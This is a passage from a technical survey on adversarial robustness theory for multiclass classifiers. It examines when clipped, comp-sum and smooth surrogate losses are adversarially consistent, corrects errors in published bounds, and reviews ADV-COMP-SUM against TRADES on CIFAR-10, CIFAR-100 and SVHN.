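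These papers cover only the zero-one loss. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the theory to losses that are convex in the predicted probabilities, including cross-entropy. For cross-entropy, the dual problem is to maximise the average of log q subject to the same constraints on sums. The triangle calculations above are small cases of this problem. On the attacker's side, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, replaces the requirement that λ cover every class.

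Their family of power losses corresponds to the comp-sum losses with τ up to 2. At τ = 2, the adversarial loss is mean absolute error, 1 − q, which is the error of a model that draws its label from its softmax probabilities. Minimising it therefore minimises the adversarial error of probabilistic classifiers, but in the 1.9γ triangle its only minimum is the three-way set of ties, at which a deterministic classifier does badly. Cross-entropy is not consistent in general even when labels are drawn at random. With two overlapping inputs of probability 0.6 and 0.4, the optimal cross-entropy model has an error of 0.48, while the best possible error is 0.4.

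For τ above 2, the loss is no longer convex in the probabilities, so the theorems do not apply. The duality requires convexity so that the attacker and the classifier can swap the order of their moves. Convexity also makes averaging two predictions at least as good as choosing one of them, which leads to ties.

For a finite dataset, the duality gives the lowest adversarial cross-entropy that any model could reach on those inputs, which can be compared with a trained network's loss. García Trillos and García Trillos computed such bounds for 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. To save time, they let at most two or three classes interact, which still gives a valid lower bound. This restriction made little difference at small radii but can matter a great deal at large ones. If three equally common classes overlap completely, constraints on pairs alone give a bound of log 2 ≈ 0.69, and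 adding the constraint on all three raises it to log 3 ≈ 1.10. For cross-entropy under pixel limits, their solver did not converge at the larger radii.

These results determine the lowest value of the surrogate and describe some models that attain it, but they do not prove consistency, which concerns the predictions of every model whose loss is close to that value. In the 1.5γ triangle, the constant model with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the model in the table have the same guaranteed probabilities and the same minimal loss, but their adversarial errors are 0.6 and 1. García Trillos and García Trillos note that the optimal cross-entropy classifier may not be unique, because the loss does not depend on points outside the attacker's reach, and that one would need a notion of uniqueness like Frank's. The 1.5γ triangle has several minimisers that differ even within the attacker's reach.

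Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, study how the lowest adversarial error computed from n random examples varies, again for the zero-one loss and probabilistic classifiers. They prove two central limit theorems, which show that this variation approximately follows a bell curve for large n. The first is for variation around the expected value for samples of size n. The second is for variation around the true value for the whole distribution, after some smoothing. The formula for the spread contains terms that link the classes, because in a sample of fixed size, more examples of one class mean fewer of the others.

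Both theorems require the dual problem to have a unique solution. Kim and Kwon prove uniqueness for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, and assume it for three or more. They also show that the optimal classifiers and attacks computed from samples converge to those of the underlying distribution, and they bound the generalization error.

A figure in the paper shows how sensitive the lowest possible error can be to tiny shifts when the attack radius is fixed. Three balls meet at a single point, and shifting one centre by 1/n separates its ball from the other two. If the classes are equally common, that shift reduces the lowest possible error from 2/3 to 1/3, however large n is.

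A unique dual solution would not be enough for a consistency theorem for deterministic predictions. The 1.9γ triangle has a unique dual solution for both the zero-one loss and cross-entropy, with all three guaranteed probabilities equal to 1/2. A multiclass version of Frank's theorem would need at least two further conditions: that randomness does not lower the best adversarial error, and that the loss at the worst reachable input determines which label is predicted throughout the ball.

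## Guarantees for max, sum and constrained losses with a clipped margin

Adversarial cross-entropy fails on the same-ball distribution because nearly tied scores bring it close to its minimum. With two classes the clipped margin loss avoids this, since at even odds a tie has loss 1 and a confident prediction has average loss 1/2. Awasthi and colleagues (2022) proved a negative result for the adversarial max, sum and constrained losses with convex auxiliary functions Φ, and positive bounds for all three with the clipped margin loss. The bounds contain minimizability gaps, which are often positive under attack. For the max and constrained losses the gaps cancel, and both are adversarially consistent for any number of classes. The sum loss can fail to be adversarially consistent with three or more classes.

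### Convex auxiliary functions fail in every family

The negative theorem applies to two classes and any convex, non-increasing Φ. It assumes that the model set H contains the model that scores zero everywhere and that, for at least one input x, some model in H predicts the same label with a positive margin at every point the attacker can reach from x. Then, for the supremum-based versions of all three families, any non-decreasing function f that bounds the excess adversarial error in terms of the excess surrogate risk is at least 1/2 everywhere.

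The proof resembles the tie example of Meunier and colleagues. All the data are at one point x, where the two labels are equally likely, and the zero model minimises the surrogate risk. Awasthi and colleagues count a tie as an error for both labels, so the zero model's adversarial error is 1, while the best possible error is 1/2.

The proof therefore depends on the tie rule, and the theorem does not cover three classes. A small change to the construction removes both limitations. The new construction keeps the data at x, with classes 1 and 2 equally likely, and adds any number of classes that never occur. Without an attacker, the conditional risk in each family is a convex function of the K scores, and swapping the scores of classes 1 and 2 leaves it unchanged. Averaging a set of scores with its swapped copy therefore never raises the risk, so scores that tie classes 1 and 2 exactly can bring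 the risk as close to its minimum as desired.

A model can use those tied scores throughout the ball but break the ties as the models hₙ do in the same-ball example. At x, it adds a tiny δ to the score of class 1 and subtracts δ from the score of class 2, and it does the opposite at every other point. Its adversarial error is 1 under any tie rule, while its adversarial surrogate risk tends to the minimum as δ shrinks. Therefore f(t) ≥ 1/2 for every t > 0 and every K ≥ 2. The hinge, squared hinge and exponential versions all fail in this way.

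### The bounds for the clipped margin loss

With the clipped margin loss in place of a convex Φ, the three families have bounds of the same form,

A(h) − A⋆(H) + Mₐ(H) ≤ c × ( S(h) − S⋆(H) + Mₛ(H) ),

for every model h in H and every distribution. The constant c and the conditions on H differ. All three theorems require H to be symmetric.

| Family | Further condition on H | Constant c |
|---|---|---|
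| Max | none | 1 / min(1, m/ρ) |
| Sum | locally ρ-consistent | 1 |
| Constrained | at every input, some model with scores that sum to zero keeps every label except the most likely one at −ρ or below throughout the ball | 1 |

In the first row, m is the smallest value, over inputs, of the largest margin that a model in H can keep over the whole ball around the input. This excludes inputs where no model keeps a positive margin, because every model has loss 1 and error 1 there.

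The term "locally ρ-consistent" comes from later work, including Zhong's thesis. It means that for every input, some model in H ranks the labels in the same order at every point the attacker can reach, and keeps any two scores at least ρ apart there. A model that ignores its input can meet this condition with the constant scores 0, ρ, 2ρ and so on. The condition fails only if the range of possible scores is too small. For a linear model with biases between −B and B, constant scores fit if ρ is at most 2B/(K − 1), which is 0.22 for ten classes and B = 1. The constrained loss needs one score of (K − 1)ρ, so in the same example constant scores fit only up to ρ = 0.11. Any ρ works for the max loss, but a large one weakens the bound. For linear models m is 2B, so B = 0.25 and ρ = 1 give c = 2.

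The proofs compare the two conditional risks at one input. For the max loss, suppose the model predicts label k throughout the ball and its lowest margin there is r. Label k then has loss 1 − min(1, r/ρ), and every other label has loss 1. If the prediction changes anywhere in the ball, every label has loss 1. Label probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the following values.

| Prediction in the ball | Conditional adversarial error | Conditional clipped max loss |
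|---|---|---|
| Class 1, margin at least ρ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class 1, lowest margin ρ/2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Class 2, margin at least ρ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Prediction changes | 1 | 1 |

The loss and the error have the same minimum, and in every row the loss exceeds it by at least as much as the error does. The bound is therefore linear, with no square root.

The clipped sum loss, by contrast, equals the number of labels that score above the correct one when all scores at a point are at least ρ apart. The attacker picks the point where this number is largest. In the example, the best model ranks the classes by probability everywhere in the ball, and its conditional risk is 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7. The lowest conditional error is still 0.5. The loss therefore depends on the order of all the labels, which is why the theorem requires a model whose order is stable across the ball. Awasthi and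 colleagues use a rearrangement inequality to show that a wrong order raises the sum loss by at least as much as it raises the error.

### Minimizability gaps under attack

The gap can be large even when H contains every measurable function. For example, if two inputs of different classes are less than 2γ apart and each has probability 1/2, the conditional minima are zero at both inputs, but no model has an adversarial error below 1/2. The gap is therefore 1/2 for the adversarial error and for all three clipped losses.

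Over all measurable functions, the lowest conditional adversarial error at an input is one minus the probability of its most likely label. Averaged over inputs, this is the lowest possible error without an attacker. The gap for the adversarial error is therefore how much the attack raises the lowest possible error. The table gives some values.

| Distribution | Lowest error without attack | Lowest error under attack | Gap |
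|---|---|---|---|
| Classes more than 2γ apart, no label noise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two inputs of different classes, less than 2γ apart | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three classes at the corners of the 1.9γ triangle | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Uniform inputs between −1 and 1, odds of three to one that reverse at zero, γ = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.075 |
| Two equally common bell curves of width 1, centres 2 apart, γ = 0.25 | 0.159 | 0.227 | 0.068 |

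In a closely related bound, for comp-sum losses with a clipped margin, the gaps are zero when the classes are more than 2γ apart, and nonzero for any distribution on which the attack makes the best classifier worse. Zhong writes that they "actually equal to zero in most common cases", as they are without an attacker. But the lemma behind the attack-free case, which Mao and colleagues credit to Steinwart, covers only losses that depend on the scores at x alone, so it does not apply to supremum-based losses.

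The distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that common image datasets fall on the favourable side, provided H contains all functions. But for a fixed architecture, if the labels are clean and the architecture can classify any image, taken alone, correctly under attack, then every conditional minimum is zero and the gap equals the lowest adversarial error in H. For example, if some network could reach at most 71% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, its gap would be 0.29.

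If a model reaches the lowest surrogate risk in H, the bounds guarantee only that its excess adversarial error is at most c × Mₛ − Mₐ. The theorems do not show that these two gap terms cancel, so this limit may be above zero.

### A direct proof for the max and constrained losses

For the clipped max and constrained losses, the gaps cancel when H contains all measurable functions. The proof compares the losses directly, without using the conditional risks.

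1. The loss is never below the adversarial zero-one loss. Suppose the attacker finds a point where the model predicts some label j instead of the correct label y. For the max loss, the margin of y there is at most zero, so the loss is 1. For the constrained loss, the scores sum to zero and j has the highest, so the score of j is at least zero and its term alone equals 1. Hence S(h) ≥ A(h) for every model h.
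2. Any classifier has scores for which the two losses are equal. For the max loss, give the predicted label the score ρ at each point and every other label 0. The margin of y is then ρ wherever the prediction is y and −ρ elsewhere, so the worst-case loss is 0 if the attacker fails and 1 if the attacker succeeds.
3. For the constrained loss, give the predicted label (K − 1)ρ and every other label −ρ, which sum to zero. If the prediction is y, every term in the loss is zero. If the prediction is j, the term for j is 1 and the others are zero.
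4. By steps 2 and 3, the lowest surrogate risk is at most the lowest adversarial error. By step 1 it is at least that. The two are therefore equal, and subtracting them from the inequality in step 1 gives

A(h) − A⋆(all) ≤ S(h) − S⋆(all).

Both losses are adversarially consistent for every distribution and every number of classes. Their bounds have a factor of 1, which *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* quotes for two classes. Awasthi and colleagues left open whether their multiclass bounds are the best possible. Here the factor of 1 cannot be improved, because the scores in steps 2 and 3 make the two sides of the bound equal.

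The clipped loss with ρ = 1 differs from cross-entropy on the 1.9γ triangle, where class 1 has probability 0.4 and the other two classes have 0.3 each.

| Model | Adversarial error | Adversarial cross-entropy | Clipped max loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions run in a cycle, each lead 0.01 | 1 | 0.698 | 1 |
| Class 1 leads by 0.01 in both its overlaps | 0.6 | 0.694 | 0.996 |
| Class 1 leads by 1 in both its overlaps | 0.6 | 0.913 | 0.6 |

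The model in the last row, which protects class 1 with a comfortable lead, has the highest cross-entropy but the lowest clipped max loss. The clipped max loss is highest for the cycle.

For the max loss, the result also holds for many restricted model sets. Suppose that the scores are continuous, that a tie counts as an error, and that H contains every positive multiple of each of its models, as a set of networks with unlimited last-layer weights does. When a model's scores are multiplied by a growing constant, the loss falls to zero wherever the attacker fails, because the lowest margin in the ball is positive and eventually exceeds ρ. The loss stays at 1 wherever the attacker succeeds. The surrogate risk therefore tends to the model's adversarial error, so the lowest surrogate risk in H again equals the lowest adversarial error in H. The excess error is then at most the excess surrogate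 risk within H, whatever the gaps are.

Scaling up the scores does not always bring the constrained loss to zero, even when the prediction is correct. For example, if the scores are 2, 1 and −3 and class 1 is correct, class 1 has the highest score, but class 2 also has a positive score and adds 1 to the loss however large the multiplier is.

### The sum loss with three or more classes

Step 1 of the proof also holds for the clipped sum loss, since each label that outranks the correct one adds 1 to the loss. Step 2 fails. If the predicted label has score ρ and the others have score 0, a wrong prediction has loss K − 1, because the correct label also ties with the K − 2 remaining labels. Spreading out the scores helps only partly, since the loss is still 2 when the correct label ranks third. The lowest sum loss can therefore exceed the lowest adversarial error, and a classifier that minimises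 one need not minimise the other.

In this example, five inputs lie on a line. The middle one has probability 0.1 and the other four have probability 0.225 each. The table shows the worst-case sum loss at each input for two models whose scores are always at least ρ apart.

| Position | Class | Probability | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.7γ | 1 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.9γ | 2 | 0.225 | 1 | 1 |
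| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9γ | 3 | 0.225 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7γ | 1 | 0.225 | 0 | 0 |
| Average sum loss | | | 0.675 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial error | | | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Model A ranks the classes 1, 2, 3 everywhere, so it always predicts class 1. At distances of 1.7γ or more from the centre, Model B ranks them 1, 2, 3 on the left and 1, 3, 2 on the right. Closer to the centre, it ranks them 2, 3, 1. Model B misclassifies the rare input in the middle, but it never ranks class 3 last for the class 3 input. It has a lower loss than Model A but a higher error.

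No choice of scores fixes this. The inputs of classes 2 and 3 are 1.8γ apart, and each is within reach of a class 1 input on its outer side. A model can protect at most 0.55 of the data, and only by protecting all three class 1 inputs; the next largest share is 0.45. A model with the lowest error must therefore predict class 1 at the centre, which the attacker can reach from the class 2 and class 3 inputs. At that point, class 1 adds 1 to the loss of each, and whichever of classes 2 and 3 scores lower has at least 1 more added to its loss. The average loss is then at least 3 × 0.225 = 0.675, but the lowest sum loss is at most 0.65. Every sequence of models that approaches the lowest sum loss therefore eventually has an adversarial error of at least 0.55, while the optimum is 0.45.

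The example is one-dimensional, so it also applies to attacks with pixel limits, and adding classes that never occur extends it to any K above 3. It does not contradict the bound for the sum loss. The labels are deterministic, so the conditional minima are zero and the bound reduces to A(h) ≤ S(h), which Model B satisfies with 0.55 ≤ 0.65. The bound allows the failure because the sum loss has a larger gap than the error. With two classes, the sum loss equals the max loss and the failure does not occur.

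### What clipping costs in training

Misclassified examples give no gradient under the clipped max loss, and neither do examples whose worst-case margin is above ρ. Suppose classes 1, 2 and 3 have scores 2, 1 and 0, class 2 is correct, and ρ = 1. The clipped max loss is 1 and its gradient is zero, whereas a small increase in the score of class 2 lowers cross-entropy by about 0.76 times the increase. At the start of training the scores are nearly equal, and the attacker can make almost every margin negative, so almost no example would give a gradient. A larger ρ does not help, because it only extends the slope to larger positive margins.

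In the sum and constrained losses, a misclassified example can still produce a gradient through some labels, but not through the highest-scoring wrong label, whose score most needs to fall.

The inner attack also stalls where the loss is flat. When the model is correct with a margin above ρ throughout a neighbourhood of the input, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is zero, so projected gradient descent cannot move. For the max loss, the attacker can search for the point with the lowest margin instead, because the loss never increases with the margin.

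Non-convexity is the deeper obstacle, and it is unavoidable because the guarantee is so strong. With a factor of 1, an algorithm that brings the clipped max loss within 0.01 of its minimum also brings the adversarial error within 0.01 of its minimum, so minimising the loss must be hard wherever minimising the error is. The hardness result of Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan for quadratic classifiers also applies to the clipped loss. Since this loss is never below the error, pushing the clipped risk below the constant in that result is just as hard. Cross-entropy is easier to minimise partly because minimising it gives a weaker guarantee on the adversarial error.

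Awasthi and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper does not show how much these difficulties matter for real networks. Zhong acknowledges the problem for the comp-sum version and trains with a smooth upper bound on the clipped loss instead.

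## Adversarial comp-sum losses and their smooth version

Clipping gives the max and constrained losses a guarantee under attack, but it leaves misclassified examples with little or no useful gradient. Mao and colleagues apply the same clipping to the comp-sum family, which contains cross-entropy, and then replace the clipped loss with a larger, smooth loss that is easier to minimise. Their bound for the clipped loss holds once two errors in the printed text are corrected. The smooth loss trains well in their experiments, but it is not adversarially consistent and fails on the same-ball distribution, as adversarial cross-entropy does.

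### The clipped comp-sum loss

An ordinary comp-sum loss adds up an exponential for every wrong label and passes the sum through the function Φ^τ. The clipped version puts the clipped margin loss Φ_ρ in place of the exponential and takes the worst input within reach:

max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ of Φ^τ( Σ over y′≠y of Φ_ρ( h(x′,y) − h(x′,y′) ) ).

Each wrong label adds 1 to the sum if it scores at least as high as the correct label, 0 if it scores at least ρ lower, and a fraction in between. When all the scores at a point are at least ρ apart, the sum is the number of labels that outrank the correct one. At τ = 0, Φ^τ leaves the sum unchanged, so the loss is the clipped sum loss. For larger τ, each additional label that outranks the correct one adds less to the loss than the one before.

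| τ | Loss if the correct label ranks second, Φ^τ(1) | Ranks third | Ranks tenth | 1/Φ^τ(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 1.56 | 4.97 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 2.30 | 1.44 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 1.37 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 2 |

The definition in the 2023 paper reverses the difference to h(x′,y′) − h(x′,y), which gives the highest possible loss to a model that scores the correct label well above all the others. This must be a mistake, because the proof in the paper's appendix uses the sign given above. Zhong's 2025 thesis repeats the mistake.

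### The constant in the theorem

Mao and colleagues assume that the model set H is symmetric and locally ρ-consistent, the condition that the clipped sum loss also needed. For every model in H and every distribution, they state that

A(h) − A⋆(H) + Mₐ(H) ≤ Φ^τ(1) × ( S(h) − S⋆(H) + Mₛ(H) ),

where S and Mₛ refer to the clipped comp-sum loss. A very small example contradicts the factor Φ^τ(1). Put all the data at one input of class 1, with two classes and τ = 1, and take a model that confidently predicts class 2 everywhere. Its adversarial error is 1 and the lowest possible error is 0. Its clipped loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69, the lowest possible loss is 0, and both gaps are zero. The right side of the inequality is then 0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.48, but the left side is 1.

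The correct factor is 1/Φ^τ(1), which is 1.44 for τ = 1 and makes the two sides equal in this example. The printed factor fails the same test for every τ > 0, because Φ^τ(1) is then below 1. Zhong's thesis also has the printed factor in both the theorem and its proof.

The theorem holds with the corrected factor. To prove it, we fix a single input and sort its label probabilities so that p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ …. Let φᵣ = Φ^τ(r − 1) be the loss when the correct label ranks r-th.

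1. Local ρ-consistency supplies a model that ranks the labels by probability throughout the ball, with scores at least ρ apart. Its conditional risk is p₁φ₁ + p₂φ₂ + …, so the lowest conditional risk in H is at most this value. This is the model that Mao and colleagues construct.
2. Take any other model, and suppose that at x it predicts the j-th most likely label. The correct label has loss at least φᵣ if it ranks r-th there. The cheapest order with label j on top keeps the remaining labels sorted, and it exceeds the value in step 1 by the sum of (pᵢ − pⱼ)(φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ) over all i < j. The term for i = 1 alone is (p₁ − pⱼ)φ₂.
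3. If the attacker can change the prediction, the predicted label also has a loss of at least φ₂ somewhere in the ball. This adds pⱼφ₂, so the excess is at least p₁φ₂.
4. The excess conditional adversarial error is p₁ − pⱼ when the prediction is stable and p₁ when the attacker can change it. In both cases the excess surrogate risk is at least φ₂ = Φ^τ(1) times the excess error. Averaging over inputs gives the bound with the factor 1/Φ^τ(1).

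With label probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and τ = 1, the best conditional risk is 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 1.10 = 0.43. A model that swaps the first two labels has risk 0.57. Its excess risk of 0.14 equals 0.69 times its excess error of 0.2.

The correction changes the guarantee by a factor of about 2 at τ = 1 and 4 at τ = 2, but not its form. The printed factor falls as τ grows, which would favour large τ, but the correct factor rises. Neither version is a strong reason to prefer one τ over another, since multiplying the loss by a constant would absorb the factor.

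### Three or more classes

With two classes, the clipped comp-sum loss is an increasing function of the clipped margin loss. It is at least Φ^τ(1) times the adversarial zero-one loss, with equality when the scores are ρ apart. The direct proof for the clipped max loss therefore applies, the gaps cancel, and the clipped comp-sum loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution.

This fails with three classes, as it did for the clipped sum loss. The example uses the same five inputs on a line and the same models A and B, but the middle input now has probability 0.04 and the others have 0.24 each. Model A always predicts class 1, while model B misclassifies the middle input so that neither class 2 nor class 3 ever ranks last on an input of that class.

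| τ | Clipped loss of model A | Clipped loss of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Adversarial error | 0.48 | 0.52 |

As before, any model with a lower error than model B must predict class 1 at the centre, so its loss is at least that of model A. Minimising the clipped loss therefore leads to an error of at least 0.52, although 0.48 is possible.

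A larger τ weakens the failure but never removes it. Model B has the lower loss whenever the ratio of the middle input's probability to that of each other input is below 1 − Φ^τ(1)/Φ^τ(2). This limit falls from 0.5 at τ = 0 to 0.25 at τ = 2, but it is positive for every τ. The largest excess error this arrangement can produce falls from 0.11 at τ = 0 to 0.08 at τ = 1 and 0.06 at τ = 2.

Mao and colleagues conclude from their theorem that, when the minimizability gaps vanish, reducing the excess clipped loss to ε reduces the excess adversarial error to a constant times ε. The gaps do not vanish for the five-input distribution. Its labels are certain and its inputs conflict, so the gap equals the lowest possible loss.

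### From the clipped loss to the smooth loss

The clipped loss is not convex, and Mao and colleagues do not train with it. They bound it from above in three steps.

1. Φ^τ is non-decreasing and has slope at most 1. An attack therefore raises the loss by at most the amount by which it raises the sum of clipped terms.
2. Each clipped term has slope at most 1/ρ. The rise in the sum is therefore at most 1/ρ times the total change in the K − 1 score differences h(x,y) − h(x,y′). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that total is at most √(K−1) times the Euclidean length of the vector of changes.
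3. At the unaltered input, the clipped term Φ_ρ(u) is never above exp(−u/ρ). The clipped loss there is therefore at most the ordinary comp-sum loss with all scores divided by ρ.

Write D(x,y) for the vector of the K − 1 score differences. The result is the smooth adversarial comp-sum loss,

comp-sum loss of h/ρ at (x, y) + ν × max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ of ‖D(x′,y) − D(x,y)‖,

with a weight ν of at least √(K−1)/ρ. The attacker now appears only in the second term, and the first is an ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. Misclassified examples have a gradient again.

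The second term measures any change in the scores, even if the prediction stays correct. Suppose there are two classes, ρ = ν = 1, and the correct label's score leads by 10 on the original picture and by 5 on the worst altered one. No attack succeeds, and the clipped loss is 0. Adversarial cross-entropy is 0.007, but the smooth loss is about 5.

Minimising the smooth loss can cause errors on unaltered inputs when the perturbation balls of inputs from different classes overlap. Suppose a class 1 input of probability 0.6 and a class 2 input of probability 0.4 lie 1.5γ apart. The lowest possible adversarial error is 0.4. A model that minimises adversarial cross-entropy can reach it and still label both unaltered inputs correctly, since each lies outside the other's ball. For the smooth loss with τ = 1 and ρ = ν = 1, letting the scores differ between the two inputs increases the second term by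 more than it reduces the first. The only minimiser therefore has the same scores at both inputs, with class 1 ahead by log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so it mislabels the class 2 input even without an attack.

For cross-entropy, the condition on ν is stricter than necessary. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to each score difference is the softmax probability of that wrong label. These probabilities add up to less than 1, so the vector of slopes has length below 1. An attack can therefore raise the cross-entropy of h/ρ by at most 1/ρ times the change in D. So if ν ≥ 1/ρ, then for any number of classes the smooth loss is at least the adversarial cross-entropy of h/ρ, which is at least the clipped loss.

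The condition matters for τ below 1, where the slope of the comp-sum loss can exceed 1. With ten classes, τ = 0.4 and ρ = 1, the published derivation requires ν ≥ 3 and so does not cover ν = 1. If ν = 1, the correct label leads each of the nine others by 0.28 at x, and the attacker can reduce every lead to zero, then the clipped loss is 4.97 and the smooth loss is 4.89, so the smooth loss is not an upper bound on the clipped loss.

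### What the bound for the smooth loss guarantees

Because the smooth loss is at least as large as the clipped loss, Mao and colleagues substitute it into the theorem. With the corrected factor, their corollary reads

A(h) − A⋆(H) + Mₐ(H) ≤ (1/Φ^τ(1)) × ( S_smooth(h) − S⋆(H) + Mₛ(H) ).

The first risk on the right is that of the smooth loss, but S⋆(H) and Mₛ(H) still belong to the clipped loss. The lowest smooth risk is usually higher than the lowest clipped risk, so even exact minimization of the smooth loss usually leaves a positive number on the right. The inequality therefore bounds the error from above but does not establish consistency. Mao and colleagues write that "a similar guarantee applies" to the smooth loss as to the clipped one, but the corollary gives no guarantee in terms of the smooth loss's own excess risk.

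An example with only label noise shows how much remains. Suppose there are two classes, τ = 1, and the same label is less likely at every input, always with probability p. A constant model, whose output an attacker cannot change, then minimises the smooth loss and has zero excess adversarial error. The corollary, however, guarantees only the following.

| Probability p of the less likely label | Lowest smooth loss | Lowest clipped loss | Guaranteed limit on the excess error | Largest excess error possible |
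|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.069 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.611 | 0.208 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row the limit equals the largest excess that any model can have, so the corollary gives no information. A better proof would not help, because the smooth loss fails at even odds. On the same-ball distribution, the ordinary cross-entropy of the earlier models hₙ tends to log 2. Between the origin and any other point, the score difference between classes 1 and 2 changes by 2/n, and each of the K − 2 other differences changes by 1/n. The second term of the smooth loss is therefore ν√(K+2)/n, which tends to zero.

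The smooth loss is at least log 2 here because the ordinary cross-entropy is. With ten classes and ρ = ν = 1, the loss of hₙ is 0.728 at n = 100 and 0.697 at n = 1000, close to the minimum of log 2 ≈ 0.693. The adversarial error of hₙ stays at 1, while the best possible error is 0.5. The smooth loss with τ = 1 is therefore not adversarially consistent, and the same calculation applies for every τ from 0 to 2.

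This example also checks the constant a second time. As n grows, the corrected corollary bounds the excess error of hₙ by 1.44 × (0.693 − 0.347) = 0.5, which hₙ attains. The printed factor would give a bound of 0.24, which is too small.

The failure comes from the convexity that makes the loss easier to train. For τ up to 1, the comp-sum loss and the added smoothness term are both convex functions of the scores. When two classes are equally likely, such a loss again favours a tie, and the smoothness term adds almost nothing if neighbouring points break the tie in different directions by tiny amounts. The failure therefore affects any loss that adds such a term to a convex base loss that treats the classes alike. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, published the same year by Mao, Mohri and Zhong with Awasthi, derives smooth adversarial losses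 from other multiclass families, and the versions with a convex base loss have the same weakness.

The smooth loss has a guarantee on well-separated data, where regions with constant label probabilities lie more than 2γ apart. A model can keep its scores constant within γ of each region, which makes the second term zero, so the smooth loss and adversarial cross-entropy have the same minimum. For τ = 1 and ν ≥ 1/ρ, the smooth loss is also at least as large as adversarial cross-entropy, so its excess risk is at least the excess adversarial cross-entropy. The earlier bound for such data therefore applies to the smooth loss, and the excess adversarial error is at most 2/β² times the excess smooth risk, where β is the gap in probability between the most likely label and the next. If the labels are also free of noise, the adversarial error is at most 1.44 times the smooth loss itself.

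*H-Consistency Guarantees for Regression* (2024) extends the same idea from classification to regression. It adds a smoothness term to standard regression losses such as the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For a sufficiently large ν, the paper gives an upper bound on the difference between a model's squared error under attack and the lowest squared error without an attack. That difference stays positive whenever attacks do unavoidable damage, so this bound also does not establish consistency. In experiments on a wheat dataset with attack radii from 0.001 to 0.01, the smooth losses outperformed direct minimisation of the adversarial squared loss.

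### The ADV-COMP-SUM experiments

Mao and colleagues' training algorithm, ADV-COMP-SUM, minimises the smooth loss plus a regularisation term. They compared it with TRADES, a 2019 method that minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty for changes in the predicted probabilities under attack. To isolate the effect of the loss, they used the same architectures and training procedure that Gowal and co-authors had used to get strong TRADES results in 2020.

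Mao and colleagues trained wide residual networks, whose names give the number of layers and the widening factor (as in WRN-70-16). They trained for 400 epochs without generated or extra data, using attacks of ten projected-gradient steps from random starting points. They averaged the weights over the course of training and used a held-out set of 1,024 images to choose which checkpoint to keep. They set ρ = ν = 1 without tuning, and used τ = 0.4 on CIFAR-10. Each epoch took about as much computation as an epoch of TRADES.

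They measured accuracy on unaltered images, under a 40-step projected-gradient attack on the margin, and under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. The attack radius was 8/255 throughout. The table gives mean percentage accuracies over three runs, with TRADES first in each pair.

| Dataset and network | Unaltered pictures | 40-step attack | AutoAttack | Lead under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
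| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34 / 86.16 | 57.90 / 59.35 | 57.05 / 57.77 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21 / 85.59 | 57.54 / 58.92 | 56.70 / 57.41 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33 / 84.50 | 55.92 / 57.28 | 55.19 / 55.79 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56 / 63.10 | 31.39 / 33.76 | 29.93 / 31.05 | 1.12 |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03 / 93.98 | 61.01 / 62.97 | 57.84 / 58.13 | 0.29 |

ADV-COMP-SUM is more accurate in every row, on both attacked and unaltered images. Its lead under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 is about 0.7 points, or 70 of the 10,000 test images. This is several times the standard deviation between runs, which is at most 0.23 points for either method, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance in training. The evidence on SVHN is weaker because the lead of 0.29 points is not much larger than the standard deviations of 0.12 and 0.19.

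The advantage also shrinks when the attack gets stronger. It is about twice as large under the 40-step attack as under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and nearly seven times as large on SVHN. Part of the apparent gain under the weaker attack therefore comes from images that are vulnerable but that the 40-step attack fails to break.

These margins provide little evidence about consistency. The ten-class experiments use τ = 0.4 and ν = 1, which does not meet the corollary's requirement that ν ≥ 3. Mao and colleagues report similar results for other common values of τ, including 1, so any effect of the constant in the theorem is too small to show up. In their tests without an attacker, however, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy by more than two points.

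The distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that the classes in these datasets are separated. If so, adversarial cross-entropy and the smooth loss (with a large enough ν) are both consistent on them, and a difference between two trained networks must come from optimisation or generalisation. Mao and colleagues suspect that generalisation is the main remaining obstacle. The smoothness term might help the network generalise by discouraging sharp changes in its scores around training pictures, but the experiments do not test that explanation separately.

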